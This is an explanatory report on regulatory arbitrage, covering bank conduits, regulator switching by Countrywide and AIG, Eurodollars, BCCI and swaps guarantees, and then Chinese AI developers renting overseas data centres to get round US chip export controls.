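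Spain and Portugal required the same capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, and their banks may have differed from banks elsewhere in other ways, but this fits well with the rest of the evidence.

Bank profits also suggest that most of these conduits existed because of the rule. If shareholders want a return 5 percentage points above the interest on short-term debt, holding $8 of capital against $100 of loans costs a bank an extra 40 cents a year. The few banks that published figures earned about 10 cents a year from each $100 in a conduit, so with full capital they would have lost 30 cents. At the 2004 charge, the capital costs 4 cents and the bank makes 6 cents. The estimate is rough, but the margin is wide enough to allow for some error.

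### Who paid in 2007

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the extra interest conduits paid on overnight commercial paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Many fund managers stopped buying the paper, much as depositors withdraw their money in a bank run, and by December the market had shrunk to $833 billion.

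No investor with a liquidity or credit guarantee lost money through the end of 2008. Only 2.5 per cent of all the paper outstanding in July 2007 went into default, all of it under weaker guarantees. Acharya and colleagues had no direct data on how much the underlying assets lost, so they assumed loss rates of 5 and 15 per cent. On those assumptions, they estimate that sponsors, most of them commercial banks, lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, and outside investors between roughly $2 billion and $5 billion. At the lower rate, a bank would lose $5 on each $100 of assets, against $0.80 of required capital. If it earned 10 cents a year on each $100, it would need 50 years to recover the loss.

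In the three days around 9 August 2007, a bank whose conduits equalled its equity lost about 1.1 percentage points more of its market value than a similar bank with no conduits. These deals had concentrated risk in the banks with the least capital, instead of spreading it around the economy as securitisation was supposed to do. The capital ratio that supervisors were watching did not reflect that risk.

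### Closing the gap

Accountants and bank supervisors both changed their rules after the crisis. Under new American accounting standards, from 2010 the treatment of a vehicle depended on who controlled it and who stood to bear significant losses, so banks could no longer keep a vehicle off their books by selling a small share of its expected loss. Bank regulators withdrew their exemption at about the same time. A bank that ran and guaranteed a conduit now generally had to count the conduit's assets as its own, and the capital required against $100 of corporate loans went back up to $8. The American state laws on frontier AI similarly add affiliates' revenue to the developer's own.

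Basel III, the international agreement of 2010, raised the amount of common equity, the most reliable form of capital, that banks had to hold. The old rules had in effect required only 2 per cent of risk-weighted assets. The new minimum was 4.5 per cent, plus a buffer of 2.5 per cent that a bank could use only if it restricted dividends and bonuses. For a $100 corporate loan, that meant $7 of common equity instead of $2.

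Basel III also made the leverage ratio an international standard. It required banks to hold core capital of at least 3 per cent of their total exposure, including many off-balance-sheet commitments, regardless of risk weights. Evidence from the years before the crisis supported this rule. In the sample that Acharya and colleagues studied, total assets rose from 1.8 times risk-weighted assets in 2000 to 2.2 times in 2006, so banks were growing faster than their officially measured risk. They also cite research showing that the plain leverage ratio was a better predictor of how bank shares performed in the crisis than the risk-weighted ratio. The risk-weighted ratio had become less informative because banks had spent years managing it.

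The leverage ratio has the weakness that the supervisors pointed out in 1988. It requires $3 of capital for a government bond and the same for a shaky loan of equal size, so a bank constrained only by this rule does better by swapping the bond for the loan. Using the leverage ratio alongside the risk-weighted ratio limits the damage, since moving assets into low-weight categories reduces the capital required only under the risk-weighted ratio. But the American experience with expected loss notes shows that even a simple ratio depends on how somebody defines what belongs to the bank.

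### Lending moves to foreign branches

Both repairs apply to banks, and a borrower who can't get a loan from a regulated bank can try another lender. Britain provided an unusually clean test of this before the crisis. A foreign bank can operate there through a subsidiary, which is a separate British company that must meet British capital rules, or through a branch, which is legally part of the foreign parent and follows the parent's home rules. When the British regulator tightened requirements, branches could carry on as before.

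Aiyar and colleagues used data from 1998 to 2007, when the Financial Services Authority (FSA) set a separate minimum capital requirement for each bank it regulated, ranging from 8 to 23 per cent of risk-weighted assets. Of the 277 banks in the sample, 173 were foreign branches, which typically faced a flat 8 per cent requirement at home. If a regulator raises a bank's requirement because its lending is going wrong, it is hard to tell how the requirement itself affected lending. But the FSA mostly based its decisions on a bank's organisation, systems and reporting, so Aiyar and colleagues treat the changes as independent of the bank's lending plans. They also adjusted for demand, using employment growth in the industries each bank lent to.

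When capital requirements rose, regulated banks cut lending, but branches of foreign banks lent more and offset about one-third of the initial reduction. For example, if regulated banks cut £900 million of loans, the branches would add about £300 million, leaving a net reduction of about £600 million. This estimate excludes other ways large companies can replace the loans, such as borrowing directly from banks abroad or selling bonds.

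In a companion paper, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) find that some of the leakage came from banking groups shifting loans between their subsidiary and branch, and a significant part from rival banks taking the business. Forcing each foreign group to choose one legal form would end the internal shifting but not the competition, so they conclude that regulators in different countries need to cooperate. Basel III provides for such cooperation on one part of the capital requirement, a buffer that rises during credit booms. If the host regulator raises the buffer, home regulators are supposed to apply the increase to their own banks' lending in that country, up to a limit.

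### American mortgages move to shadow banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, much US mortgage lending moved from banks to shadow banks, which take no deposits and face no bank capital requirement. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018), by Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru, reports that shadow banks' share of new home mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Some of these lenders, such as Quicken Loans, took applications almost entirely online.

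Buchak and colleagues tested whether regulation was responsible by comparing places where local banks faced heavier new burdens with places where the burdens were lighter. They studied four changes: higher capital requirements, tougher treatment of the right to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over past mortgages, and the closure of a lenient supervisor, whose banks passed to a stricter one. In each case, banks pulled back more where the burden was heavier, and shadow banks partly filled the gap.

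Local comparisons can show that a burden mattered, but not how much of the national growth it explains. To estimate that share, the four economists built a model of the mortgage market, which attributes roughly 60 per cent of shadow banks' growth to regulation and 30 per cent to technology. These shares are less certain than they look. Chicago Booth's *What’s Driving the Growth in ‘Shadow Banking’* reports slightly different figures from the same team's May 2017 draft on the same market, up to 55 per cent for regulation and 35 per cent for technology.

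The causes also overlap. A bank that had lost heavily in 2008 might have cut back on mortgages with or without new rules, and lawsuits are a different kind of burden from capital requirements. Online lenders charged slightly more than others, which suggests that borrowers were paying for convenience, but those lenders might not have grown so large if banks had competed harder. Government support also helped online lenders, which relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy or guarantee standard mortgages, and so had little need to hold loans themselves. A later paper by Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, once titled *The Limits of Shadow Banks*, finds that disruptions in the market where lenders sell their loans, such as central bank bond-buying, affect lending considerably more than changes in capital requirements do.

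A bank that stops making mortgages hasn't practised arbitrage, but other companies continued the lending, so the rule lost some of its effect even though no regulated company had moved anything. This is different from the risk people usually worry about, which is that a regulated company will leave. It also differs from the use of conduits, where the same banks kept the same risk under another name and supervisors could in principle trace it back to them.

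### Looser rules again

The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system for the G20 governments, estimated that non-bank financial institutions held about $257 trillion at the end of 2024, or 51 per cent of all financial assets. That total includes pension funds and insurers, most of which do nothing like banking, so shadow banking is much smaller than the total suggests.

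American banks' loans to non-bank financial companies passed $1 trillion in the Federal Reserve's weekly figures in the mid-2020s. Some of this money goes to private credit funds, which lend to companies that might once have borrowed from the bank itself. A direct loan to such a company has a risk weight of 100 per cent and needs $8 of capital per $100. If the bank instead lends to a fund that holds a pool of company loans, and the deal qualifies as a senior claim on a securitisation, the risk weight can be as low as 20 per cent, which requires $1.60. Some of this difference is justified because the fund's investors take the first losses, whereas the conduits had no sizeable layer of investors to do so. Still, the bank is once again funding corporate loans indirectly with a fraction of the capital, and nobody will know whether that is enough until there is a bad recession.

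Meanwhile the requirements have been coming down, much as Coffee's account of relapse would predict. In July 2023 American regulators proposed the last part of Basel III in a form that would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by about 19 per cent. Banks campaigned hard against it, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision outlined a version with a 9 per cent increase. Neither version took effect. In November 2025 the agencies relaxed the leverage ratio for the largest banks, lowering the requirement for their main deposit-taking subsidiaries from 6 per cent to at most 4. The agencies repeated an objection from 1988, arguing that the old ratio had discouraged banks from trading in government bonds.

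British regulators have also moved towards looser capital standards. In December 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee cut its benchmark for core capital across the banking system from 14 to 13 per cent of risk-weighted assets. Earlier that year the Bank's regulatory arm had postponed its version of the last Basel III rules to 1 January 2027, to see first what the United States would do.

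## What happened when banks could choose their regulator or their country?

Setting up a conduit required lawyers, investors and a carefully worded guarantee. American banks could also take the simpler step of changing the supervisor who applied the rules to them, without moving any loans, branches or employees.

A US bank operates under a charter, a licence from the federal government or a state that determines who supervises it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, which have federal charters. A state-chartered bank answers to its state's banking department and to either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Until 2011, a mortgage lender could also become a federal thrift, or savings institution, under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Rezende explains in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory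 Ratings* (2014) that a bank can switch charters without permission from the chartering authority it is leaving, although the new one is supposed to reject unsound applicants.

The OCC and most state banking departments are funded by fees from the banks they supervise, so losing a large bank reduces their income. Rosen (2005) reports in *Switching primary federal regulators* that the OCC lost fees worth 2 per cent of its budget when Chase Manhattan took a state charter after a merger in 1995. When Chase's successor returned to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27 per cent of its revenue. The risk of such losses gives agencies a reason to be lenient with their largest banks. In 1974, Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned that banks sometimes played the agencies off against one another.

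### Countrywide and AIG under the Office of Thrift Supervision

On 5 March 2007 the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) let the mortgage lender Countrywide convert its national bank into a federal thrift. The conversion would change only the bank's supervisor and the supervisor's rules. The bank would keep its existing facilities and main lines of business, according to the agency's *OTS Approves Countrywide Application* (2007).

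Countrywide's chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, said the company wanted one main regulator instead of two and liked the thrift regulator's focus on housing, according to *Countrywide Plans Thrift Conversion* (National Mortgage News). *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) recounts less flattering reasons from the official inquiry into the financial crisis. The inquiry found that the OCC had been examining Countrywide's property appraisals more closely, and that the Federal Reserve had criticized option ARMs, mortgages that let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt grew.

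The switch soon benefited Countrywide. HousingWire reported that its old regulators had required it to record a loss as soon as it eased the terms of a loan. Under the OTS, it could avoid this by showing that the collateral was still strong. By June it was easing terms on about 2,000 loans a month, roughly twice as many as a year earlier.

The OTS gained too, since Countrywide's fees would cover about 5 per cent of its budget. Another thrift, Washington Mutual, supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's revenue, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a report by a US Senate subcommittee. A senior OTS official said the agency had told Countrywide not to expect easier treatment. UPI (2008) reported that by late November 2008 the government had seized IndyMac, Washington Mutual and Downey, three of the largest institutions the agency regulated.

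Countrywide's case is better evidence of why a lender would want to switch regulators, and how easily it could, than of what the switch did. Its losses are poor evidence of the switch's effects because it had made many of its worst loans under its previous regulators, and within a year of switching it had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America.

AIG, the insurance group, is a less clear case of arbitrage. It obtained a thrift charter in 1999, which made the OTS the supervisor of the entire global conglomerate. The thrift had $1.1 billion in assets, according to *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (2010), the testimony of an OTS regional director. The group had $1 trillion at the end of 2007, about a thousand times as much. In January 2007 the European Union accepted OTS supervision of financial conglomerates as equivalent to its own. Finn's testimony does not give AIG's reasons for wanting a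 thrift, and an insurer might simply have wanted to offer banking services.

AIG needed a rescue in 2008 partly because its subsidiary AIG Financial Products had sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. By Finn's account, the subsidiary wrote most of its swaps between 2003 and 2005, when the OTS was already supervising the group. Finn also pointed out that the subsidiary was operating long before the OTS arrived, and that Congress had designed the agency's powers over parent companies to protect the thrift and its depositors. The swaps required AIG to hand over billions of dollars in collateral if markets fell or its credit rating was cut. The official who had run the OTS team told ProPublica that "we missed the impact" (*Was AIG Watchdog Not Up To The Job?*).

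The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) downgraded AIG's rating in March 2008, six months before the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent the company $85 billion. At a later hearing, an OTS official told senators that the agency had been AIG's regulator. One senator replied that he thought the senators had assumed AIG didn't have one, according to a story carried by LAist.

### Abolishing the agency

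The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the government had let financial firms choose their regulators in "a race to the weakest supervisor". It also concluded that regulators had plenty of power and chose not to use it, so by its account letting firms switch regulators was only part of the problem.

In July 2009, before Congress acted, the agencies' joint council, the FFIEC, announced that charter changes must not undermine current or planned supervisory action. A bank that switched was supposed to keep its existing rating. A year later the Dodd-Frank Act abolished the OTS and restricted charter changes by troubled banks. HousingWire reported that the OCC had to absorb the OTS's operations by 21 July 2011. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC took over other functions. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks* gave guidance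 on the new restrictions in November 2012.

The agency's authority over AIG as a group had already ended in September 2008. Finn explained that AIG was no longer legally a thrift holding company once the government took its stake. *AIG Remains in TARP*, a federal report on the bailout, later noted that AIG's financial businesses outside insurance had gone more than two years without a banking regulator overseeing them as a whole.

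### The same bank under two examiners

Two famous failures can't show whether American supervisors differed in strictness. Comparing the ratings of state and national banks can't show this either, because banks choose their charters and a risky bank may seek out a lenient supervisor.

Agarwal, Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi avoided this problem by comparing federal and state examiners at the same bank, using inspections from 1996 to 2010. After a 1994 law intended to cut red tape, the two kinds of examiner took turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, every 12 months or, for small banks, every 18. Only banks in good condition took part in the rotation, and among them the schedule decided which examiner came next, regardless of the bank's condition.

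Examiners summarise a bank's condition in a rating called CAMELS, which runs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A rating of 3 or worse brings more inspections and often higher fees and enforcement action. Federal examiners made 62 per cent of the downgrades in the sample and 69 per cent of those to 3 or worse, and state examiners made the rest. State examiners also made 55 per cent of the upgrades, which partly offset the federal downgrades. The gap between federal and state examiners was widest in ratings of management quality, which leave the most room for judgement.

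Banks responded to federal inspections by reporting more bad loans, more capital and lower profits in the quarters that followed. Some of these changes began two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks were preparing for a stricter inspection.

Federal examiners' severity had no measurable effect on loan growth, and leniency seemed to delay action on weak banks. This is evidence against the possibility that state examiners were right and federal ones too harsh. A one standard deviation increase in the gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was correlated with a 40 per cent higher chance of later serious trouble. Agarwal and colleagues wrote in their 2013 draft that inconsistent supervision "adversely impacts" how well regulation works, but in the 2014 version they wrote that it "may" do so.

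State examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high and where their departments were short of money and skilled staff. The study found no support for corruption as a main cause. A supervisor can therefore be lenient without trying to attract banks, and a bank that is free to choose its supervisor can still take advantage of that leniency. A newer study, *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), uses the same rotation and also treats state examiners as more lenient.

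### Did banks that switched get softer treatment?

Rosen found little sign of a race to the bottom. Banks switched their main federal regulator 2,298 times between 1977 and 2003, about 85 times a year, and 10.8 per cent of banks switched at least once. Rosen's main analysis excludes the third of switches that followed mergers, because the combined bank often had to pick one regulator anyway.

For the rest, profits relative to assets rose by about a tenth between the year before the switch and five years after it. Equity fell by about a twentieth relative to assets, but broader measures of risk didn't get worse. Rosen concluded that switching was mostly good for banks and did society no visible harm. An earlier paper, *Is Three a Crowd?* (Rosen 2003), described one way this could work. Some examiners want an easy job and resist any change that would make a bank harder to inspect, and a well-run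 bank can escape them by switching.

Rezende studied inspections from 1993 to 2012 and reached a more worrying conclusion. Among national banks rated 3, roughly two-thirds of those that switched charters got a better rating at the next inspection, compared with about a third of those that did not. The new regulator might have been lenient, or it might have accepted only banks that were already recovering.

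Rezende used the fees to separate the two explanations. Fees depend largely on a bank's size and jump at certain thresholds, such as $50 million in assets in New York, so two equally safe banks on either side of a threshold can have quite different reasons to switch. By this method, switching cut the chance of a rating of 3 or worse to almost zero, from 12 per cent for national banks and 14 per cent for state banks. Simpler estimates put the chance after switching at 4 or 5 per cent. Rezende acknowledges that most of the difference comes from the model's mathematical form, not the fee data, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The sample also covers only banks with $20 million to $500 million in assets, a tiny fraction of Countrywide's size.

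Most banks that switched regulators survived, but they failed more often than others with the same rating, as would be expected if their new regulators had rated them too generously. Among banks with the top rating at the end of 2006, those that had switched in the previous four years were about three times as likely to fail by 2012. Among banks rated 2, those that had switched were about 50 per cent more likely to fail.

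A new regulator can also help a bank by being slow to inspect it. Silverton Bank moved to the OCC in August 2007 with a rating of 2, although OCC examiners had already noticed significant weaknesses. The agency didn't complete its first full inspection until June 2008, when it lowered the rating to 5. By then 17 months had passed since the previous full inspection, and the limit was 12. Silverton failed in 2009.

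The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Rosen's data end in 2003, before the crisis exposed many weak banks. Rezende also reports that Rosen found more failures among banks that switched after 1991, though Rosen doubted that switching caused them. Both findings are consistent with most banks switching for lower fees or a more helpful regulator, and a minority switching to escape bad news.

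American banks can still choose their regulator. According to a legal scholar quoted by the Richmond Fed, most switches in the years after the crisis were by small banks moving to state charters, where they found their regulator easier to reach. More recently, Colorado and other states have tried to apply their interest-rate caps to state-chartered banks based elsewhere. *Does Your Bank's Charter Align With Its Strategy?*, published by Bank Director, describes how this gives consumer lenders a strong reason to prefer a national charter.

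### Dollars in London

A bank can sometimes move business to another country by changing only an entry in its books. A Eurodollar is a dollar deposit in a bank outside the United States. The market began in London in the 1950s, when the United States capped interest on deposits and required banks to hold part of each deposit as reserves that earned nothing. If a bank must hold $5 of every $100 in reserve and could otherwise lend that $5 at 8 per cent, the rule costs it 40 cents a year per $100 deposited. An American bank's London branch avoided that cost and could pay depositors market rates.

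Both rules depended on where a deposit was held. A company could avoid them by moving its deposit from a bank's New York office to its London branch, and it would still have a claim on the same bank in the same currency. Arbitrage was only one reason the market grew. Soviet-bloc banks wanted to keep dollars where Washington couldn't freeze them, and in the 1960s American limits on lending abroad pushed more business to London.

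The Federal Reserve worried mainly about Eurodollars flowing back into the United States. When market interest rates rose above the legal cap on deposit rates in 1969, large American banks lost deposits at home and replaced them by borrowing from their own foreign branches. That borrowing more than doubled within the year. The Federal Reserve then required reserves of 10 per cent on any increase above a base amount. This made it more expensive to bring Eurodollars home, but did little to stop the market growing abroad.

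A decade later, American officials tried and failed to persuade other central banks to agree on common reserve requirements for the market. London made good money from the market, and Britain had little to gain from driving the business away. In December 1981 the United States instead allowed banks to open "international banking facilities", sets of accounts at their American offices that could take foreigners' deposits free of reserve requirements and interest caps. Congress had already voted to phase out the caps on most domestic deposits. The government won back some of the business, mainly by giving up the rules that had driven it out.

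### BCCI, a bank without a lead regulator

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), founded in 1972, divided itself between countries so that no authority was responsible for the whole. Its Luxembourg holding company owned two main banks, one registered in Luxembourg and one in the Cayman Islands. Its managers worked largely from London, and it did business in about 70 countries. For years, different accounting firms audited the two banks.

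The group was formally based in Luxembourg but did almost no business there, and Luxembourg's banking supervisor had no authority over the holding company. The Bank of England could see the group's large operation in London but treated Luxembourg as the lead supervisor. In the late 1980s, supervisors from several countries began meeting together to share information, but none of them took charge.

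This structure was legal, but BCCI used it to hide illegal conduct, including false accounts, secret ownership of American banks and money laundering. Avoidance therefore made evasion easier. Regulators in several countries closed the bank on 5 July 1991, after auditors reported fraud on a huge scale.

New rules soon followed. In December 1991 Congress required foreign banks to get the Federal Reserve's approval before opening American offices, and approval depended on whether a regulator in the bank's home country supervised the entire group. The Basel Committee adopted a similar minimum standard in 1992. In 1995 the EU required a bank's head office to be in the country where it was registered, so a bank could no longer register in one member state and be run from another.

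### Swaps without a guarantee

After AIG's collapse, Dodd-Frank required dealers to put many swaps through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller, and to trade them on open platforms. In July 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees most of the swaps market, issued guidance on how these rules applied abroad. A trade between a US bank's London affiliate and a French bank was generally covered if the US parent guaranteed the affiliate's debts. Otherwise, the CFTC generally treated it as a trade between two foreigners.

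Several of the largest American banks removed the guarantees, and their foreign affiliates continued trading with other foreign dealers outside the American rules. Some of the traders stayed in New York and recorded the deals in London.

Unlike the conduits' sponsors, these parents gave up a legal obligation. But a bank that let its London dealer collapse would have had trouble finding anyone to trade with afterwards, so other dealers could reasonably expect a rescue anyway. No large affiliate has failed since to test that expectation, so the harm from this episode is still hypothetical. The gap also narrowed when the EU's clearing requirement for interest-rate swaps began in 2016, three years after the American one.

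Within four months, in November 2013, the CFTC's staff advised that American trading rules applied if employees in the United States regularly arranged the deals. The industry protested, and within two weeks the CFTC's staff had suspended enforcement, which they never resumed. In May 2016 the CFTC adopted a stronger rule on margin, the collateral that covers losses on swaps outside clearing houses. It covered foreign subsidiaries whose results appeared in an American parent's accounts, with or without a guarantee. A 2020 rule on the agency's other cross-border requirements was looser and exempted most bank-owned dealers that already had a banking supervisor.

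### Does bank money flow towards lighter rules?

*Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) compared the money banks sent from 26 countries to about 120 others between 1996 and 2007 with survey data on each country's banking rules. More money went to countries whose rules were lighter than those at home. The effect was much stronger when the receiving country was rich and protected property and creditors well, because banks wanted light supervision but also courts that would enforce their loans.

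This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the examiner rotation, because countries differ in many ways that a survey can't record. But it fits the individual cases well, since London attracted both the Eurodollars and the swaps.

In *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play*, Ongena, Popov and Udell (2013) studied banks' lending abroad, using data on 155 banks and 9,613 firms they lent to in 16 countries, mostly in eastern Europe. Banks that faced tighter restrictions on their activities at home had lower lending standards abroad. Higher capital requirements at home had a similar but weaker effect.

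Banks from countries that made it easy to open a new bank also took more risk abroad, probably because competition at home reduced their profits. Easy entry is a light rule, so strictness alone doesn't explain the risk-taking. All these effects were smaller when the home supervisor was effective.

### How long did regulators take?

| What banks did | When it began | First lasting response | Delay |
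|---|---|---|---|
| Took dollar deposits in London | Mid-1950s | Reserve requirement on US banks' borrowing from abroad, 1969 | About 14 years |
| Split a group between countries (BCCI) | 1972 | Closure, July 1991 | About 19 years |
| Moved to a lighter supervisor (Countrywide) | March 2007 | Dodd-Frank Act, July 2010 | 3 years 4 months |
| Removed guarantees from foreign swaps dealers | From 2013 | Margin rule, May 2016 | Under 3 years |

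These delays are only roughly comparable. BCCI was hiding fraud, so its regulators had less information, and in the 1950s few officials thought the London dollar market needed a response. The delays are much shorter if counted from the scandal. Congress acted five months after BCCI closed and 22 months after AIG's rescue.

The swaps rule was the quickest of the four responses, and it came without a new crisis or a failed bank. The CFTC was enforcing a new law, and its officials were watching for this kind of move. Even so, a dealer that removed its guarantees in 2013 had more than two years before the margin rule arrived, and the 2020 rule later let it keep much of its remaining advantage. A bank that opened a London branch in the 1950s would have had more than a decade before regulators responded.

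## Have AI developers moved training to escape rules?

An AI developer can train a model in another country without opening a branch there. It can rent a data centre, send in its data and code over the internet, and download the finished weights. Chinese developers have done this on a large scale, and theirs is the clearest case of AI companies moving training because of a rule. That rule was an American export control meant to keep advanced computing power from a rival state, and it imposed no safety duties on models.

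### Renting chips instead of buying them

In April 2025 the US government moved to restrict sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Chinese tech companies then steadily increased their training abroad, according to two people with direct knowledge of the matter cited in *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a Financial Times story published in The Irish Times. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia, where Chinese demand had fuelled a data centre boom in Singapore and Malaysia.

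Both companies would probably have rented some of this capacity even without the bans, because they also use data centres in the region to serve foreign customers. But DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans and continued training in China, which suggests that the chip shortage led the other two to train abroad. One company is thin evidence, but DeepSeek is the right comparison because it worked in the same industry under the same government and differed only in having enough chips. Chinese law also keeps some training in the country. Developers may not take private data abroad, so they have to train in China when a Chinese client wants a model customised on its own records.

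The leases were possible because American rules treated owning a chip and using one differently. Because the licence requirement for advanced chips depends on where a buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered, a Chinese company could not get round the ban by buying through a Malaysian subsidiary. The government confirmed in May 2026 that this still applied, as CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports. (Moving the parent itself abroad, as the Chinese start-up Manus did when it went to Singapore, is a different manoeuvre.)

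However, a data centre with non-Chinese owners could buy the chips and sell time on them to a Chinese customer. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued an opinion that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. It reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A chip in Malaysia therefore did not count as an export to China, even if a Chinese customer was using it remotely. Developers could use chips they had never owned, much as banks before 2008 had used conduits to keep the risk of loans that were no longer on their books.

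*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, calls these rentals "perfectly legal" under the law as of May 2026. That makes them avoidance rather than evasion, though perhaps not in every case. The US government has since made assertions about the legal status of earlier deals, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes those assertions as "contestable".

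### The rule that never took effect

In its last days, the Biden administration had tried to narrow the gap. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips around the world, with controls on destination, volume and end user, according to Mondaq's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence*. Before the rule, a shipment to a Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia generally needed no licence. Tan explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security could restrict a foreign cloud by attaching conditions to the export licence for its chips. It could not do this for shipments that needed no licence.

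In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Within about a month, the US government had made it harder for Chinese companies to buy chips and dropped its main restriction on renting them. Tan describes the rule's steps on cloud access as limited, so enforcing it might have slowed the leasing without ending it.

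### How much computing power did they rent?

Three deals give an idea of the scale. The last column is a rough estimate of how long each set of chips would take to perform 10^26 operations, the compute threshold in the American state laws. It assumes that all the chips in a set work on the same training run, each at 40 per cent of its theoretical peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second.

| Customer | Location | Nvidia Blackwell chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
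|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | Indonesia | About 2,300 | About 18 months |
| Tencent | Japan | 15,000 | About 12 weeks |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | About 36,000 | About 5 weeks |

The first two cases come from Tan, who puts the price of Tencent's deal at $1.2 billion. Tan also says INF Tech's cluster is big enough to adapt a frontier model but far too small to train a new one. ByteDance's cluster is much larger. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) reports that the Malaysian cloud company Aolani, which had previously run about $100 million of hardware, was building a cluster worth more than $2.5 billion for ByteDance to use. Nvidia said it had no objection.

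Totals are much harder to determine, because data centres don't publish lists of tenants. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) estimated that 32 per cent of working data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had Chinese owners or tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63 per cent. The article also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented foreign capacity makes up 23 per cent of China's computing power in 2026 and could reach 32 per cent in 2027.

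ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total supply as equivalent to about 2.8 million H100 chips, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Taking 23 per cent of the central figure gives the equivalent of roughly 640,000 H100s abroad. The two estimates come from different methods, so their product could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even half that amount would be enough for several large training runs at once.

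### Washington closes most of the gap

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the controls on owning chips to cover using them. The rule took effect three days later. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to a company with a Chinese parent. A foreign data centre that later takes on such a customer also needs a licence. Data centres that already had Chinese customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face export restrictions.

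"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 and a B200, a Blackwell chip, about 36,000, so the limit is around 760 H100s or 330 B200s. ByteDance's Malaysian cluster is about a hundred times the limit. A customer can't stay under the limit by dividing a training run among several small sites, because the sites would have to be linked to train a single model, and the rule adds together data centres that operators have linked to work as one.

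The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company and the exporter files reports. It formally repeals the Diffusion Rule but does part of what that rule would have done.

Companies still have some ways around the rules. Commercial recommender systems, which choose the next video or product a user sees, are exempt, and ByteDance runs some of the largest in the world. A data centre owner may struggle to tell whether a customer is using its chips to rank videos or to train a language model. Tan had warned earlier in the year that renters could hide behind shell companies or disguise their location, and that cloud providers would have to do much of the checking.

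The rule is also aimed at data centres overseas. Chips that an American company buys and installs in the United States have not been exported, so a Chinese developer that rents them over the internet appears to be outside the rule. Tan thinks this second gap has probably been used less, because Chinese companies know how easily the US government can collect intelligence on American soil. The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau close the gap by treating remote access as an export. The House of Representatives passed the bill in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*.

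Washington may have left the gap open partly by choice. Tan gives several reasons for doing so. Rentals earned money for American companies, gave intelligence agencies a possible view of Chinese work, and let Washington keep the threat of cutting off access, which it could carry out only once. If Washington closed the gap, China could retaliate by limiting exports of rare earths, as it did in 2025, and foreign data centres might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork. Supporters of controls, however, argued that it made no sense to ban the sale of a chip but allow its use.

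It is too early to see the effect on training, but Chinese developers expect it to hurt. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Garcia Herrero reports that two leading Chinese chips perform 55 to 75 per cent below the ageing H100.

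The leases are good evidence that training can move quickly when developers have a strong enough reason, but poor evidence that a reporting duty would be enough. In the condition for when moving is worthwhile, the yearly saving s was enormous, because these companies depended on foreign chips and risked falling a generation behind without them. The cost of moving, K, was little more than the rent, and they lost no sales. A safety law that requires a published framework and some incident reports would not take away any chips.

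### Copyright and the location of the servers

Copyright law may give developers another reason to care where they train. A developer has to copy books, photographs and web pages onto its servers before a model can learn from them. National copyright laws mostly govern copying done inside the country, so the location of those servers can determine which law applies.

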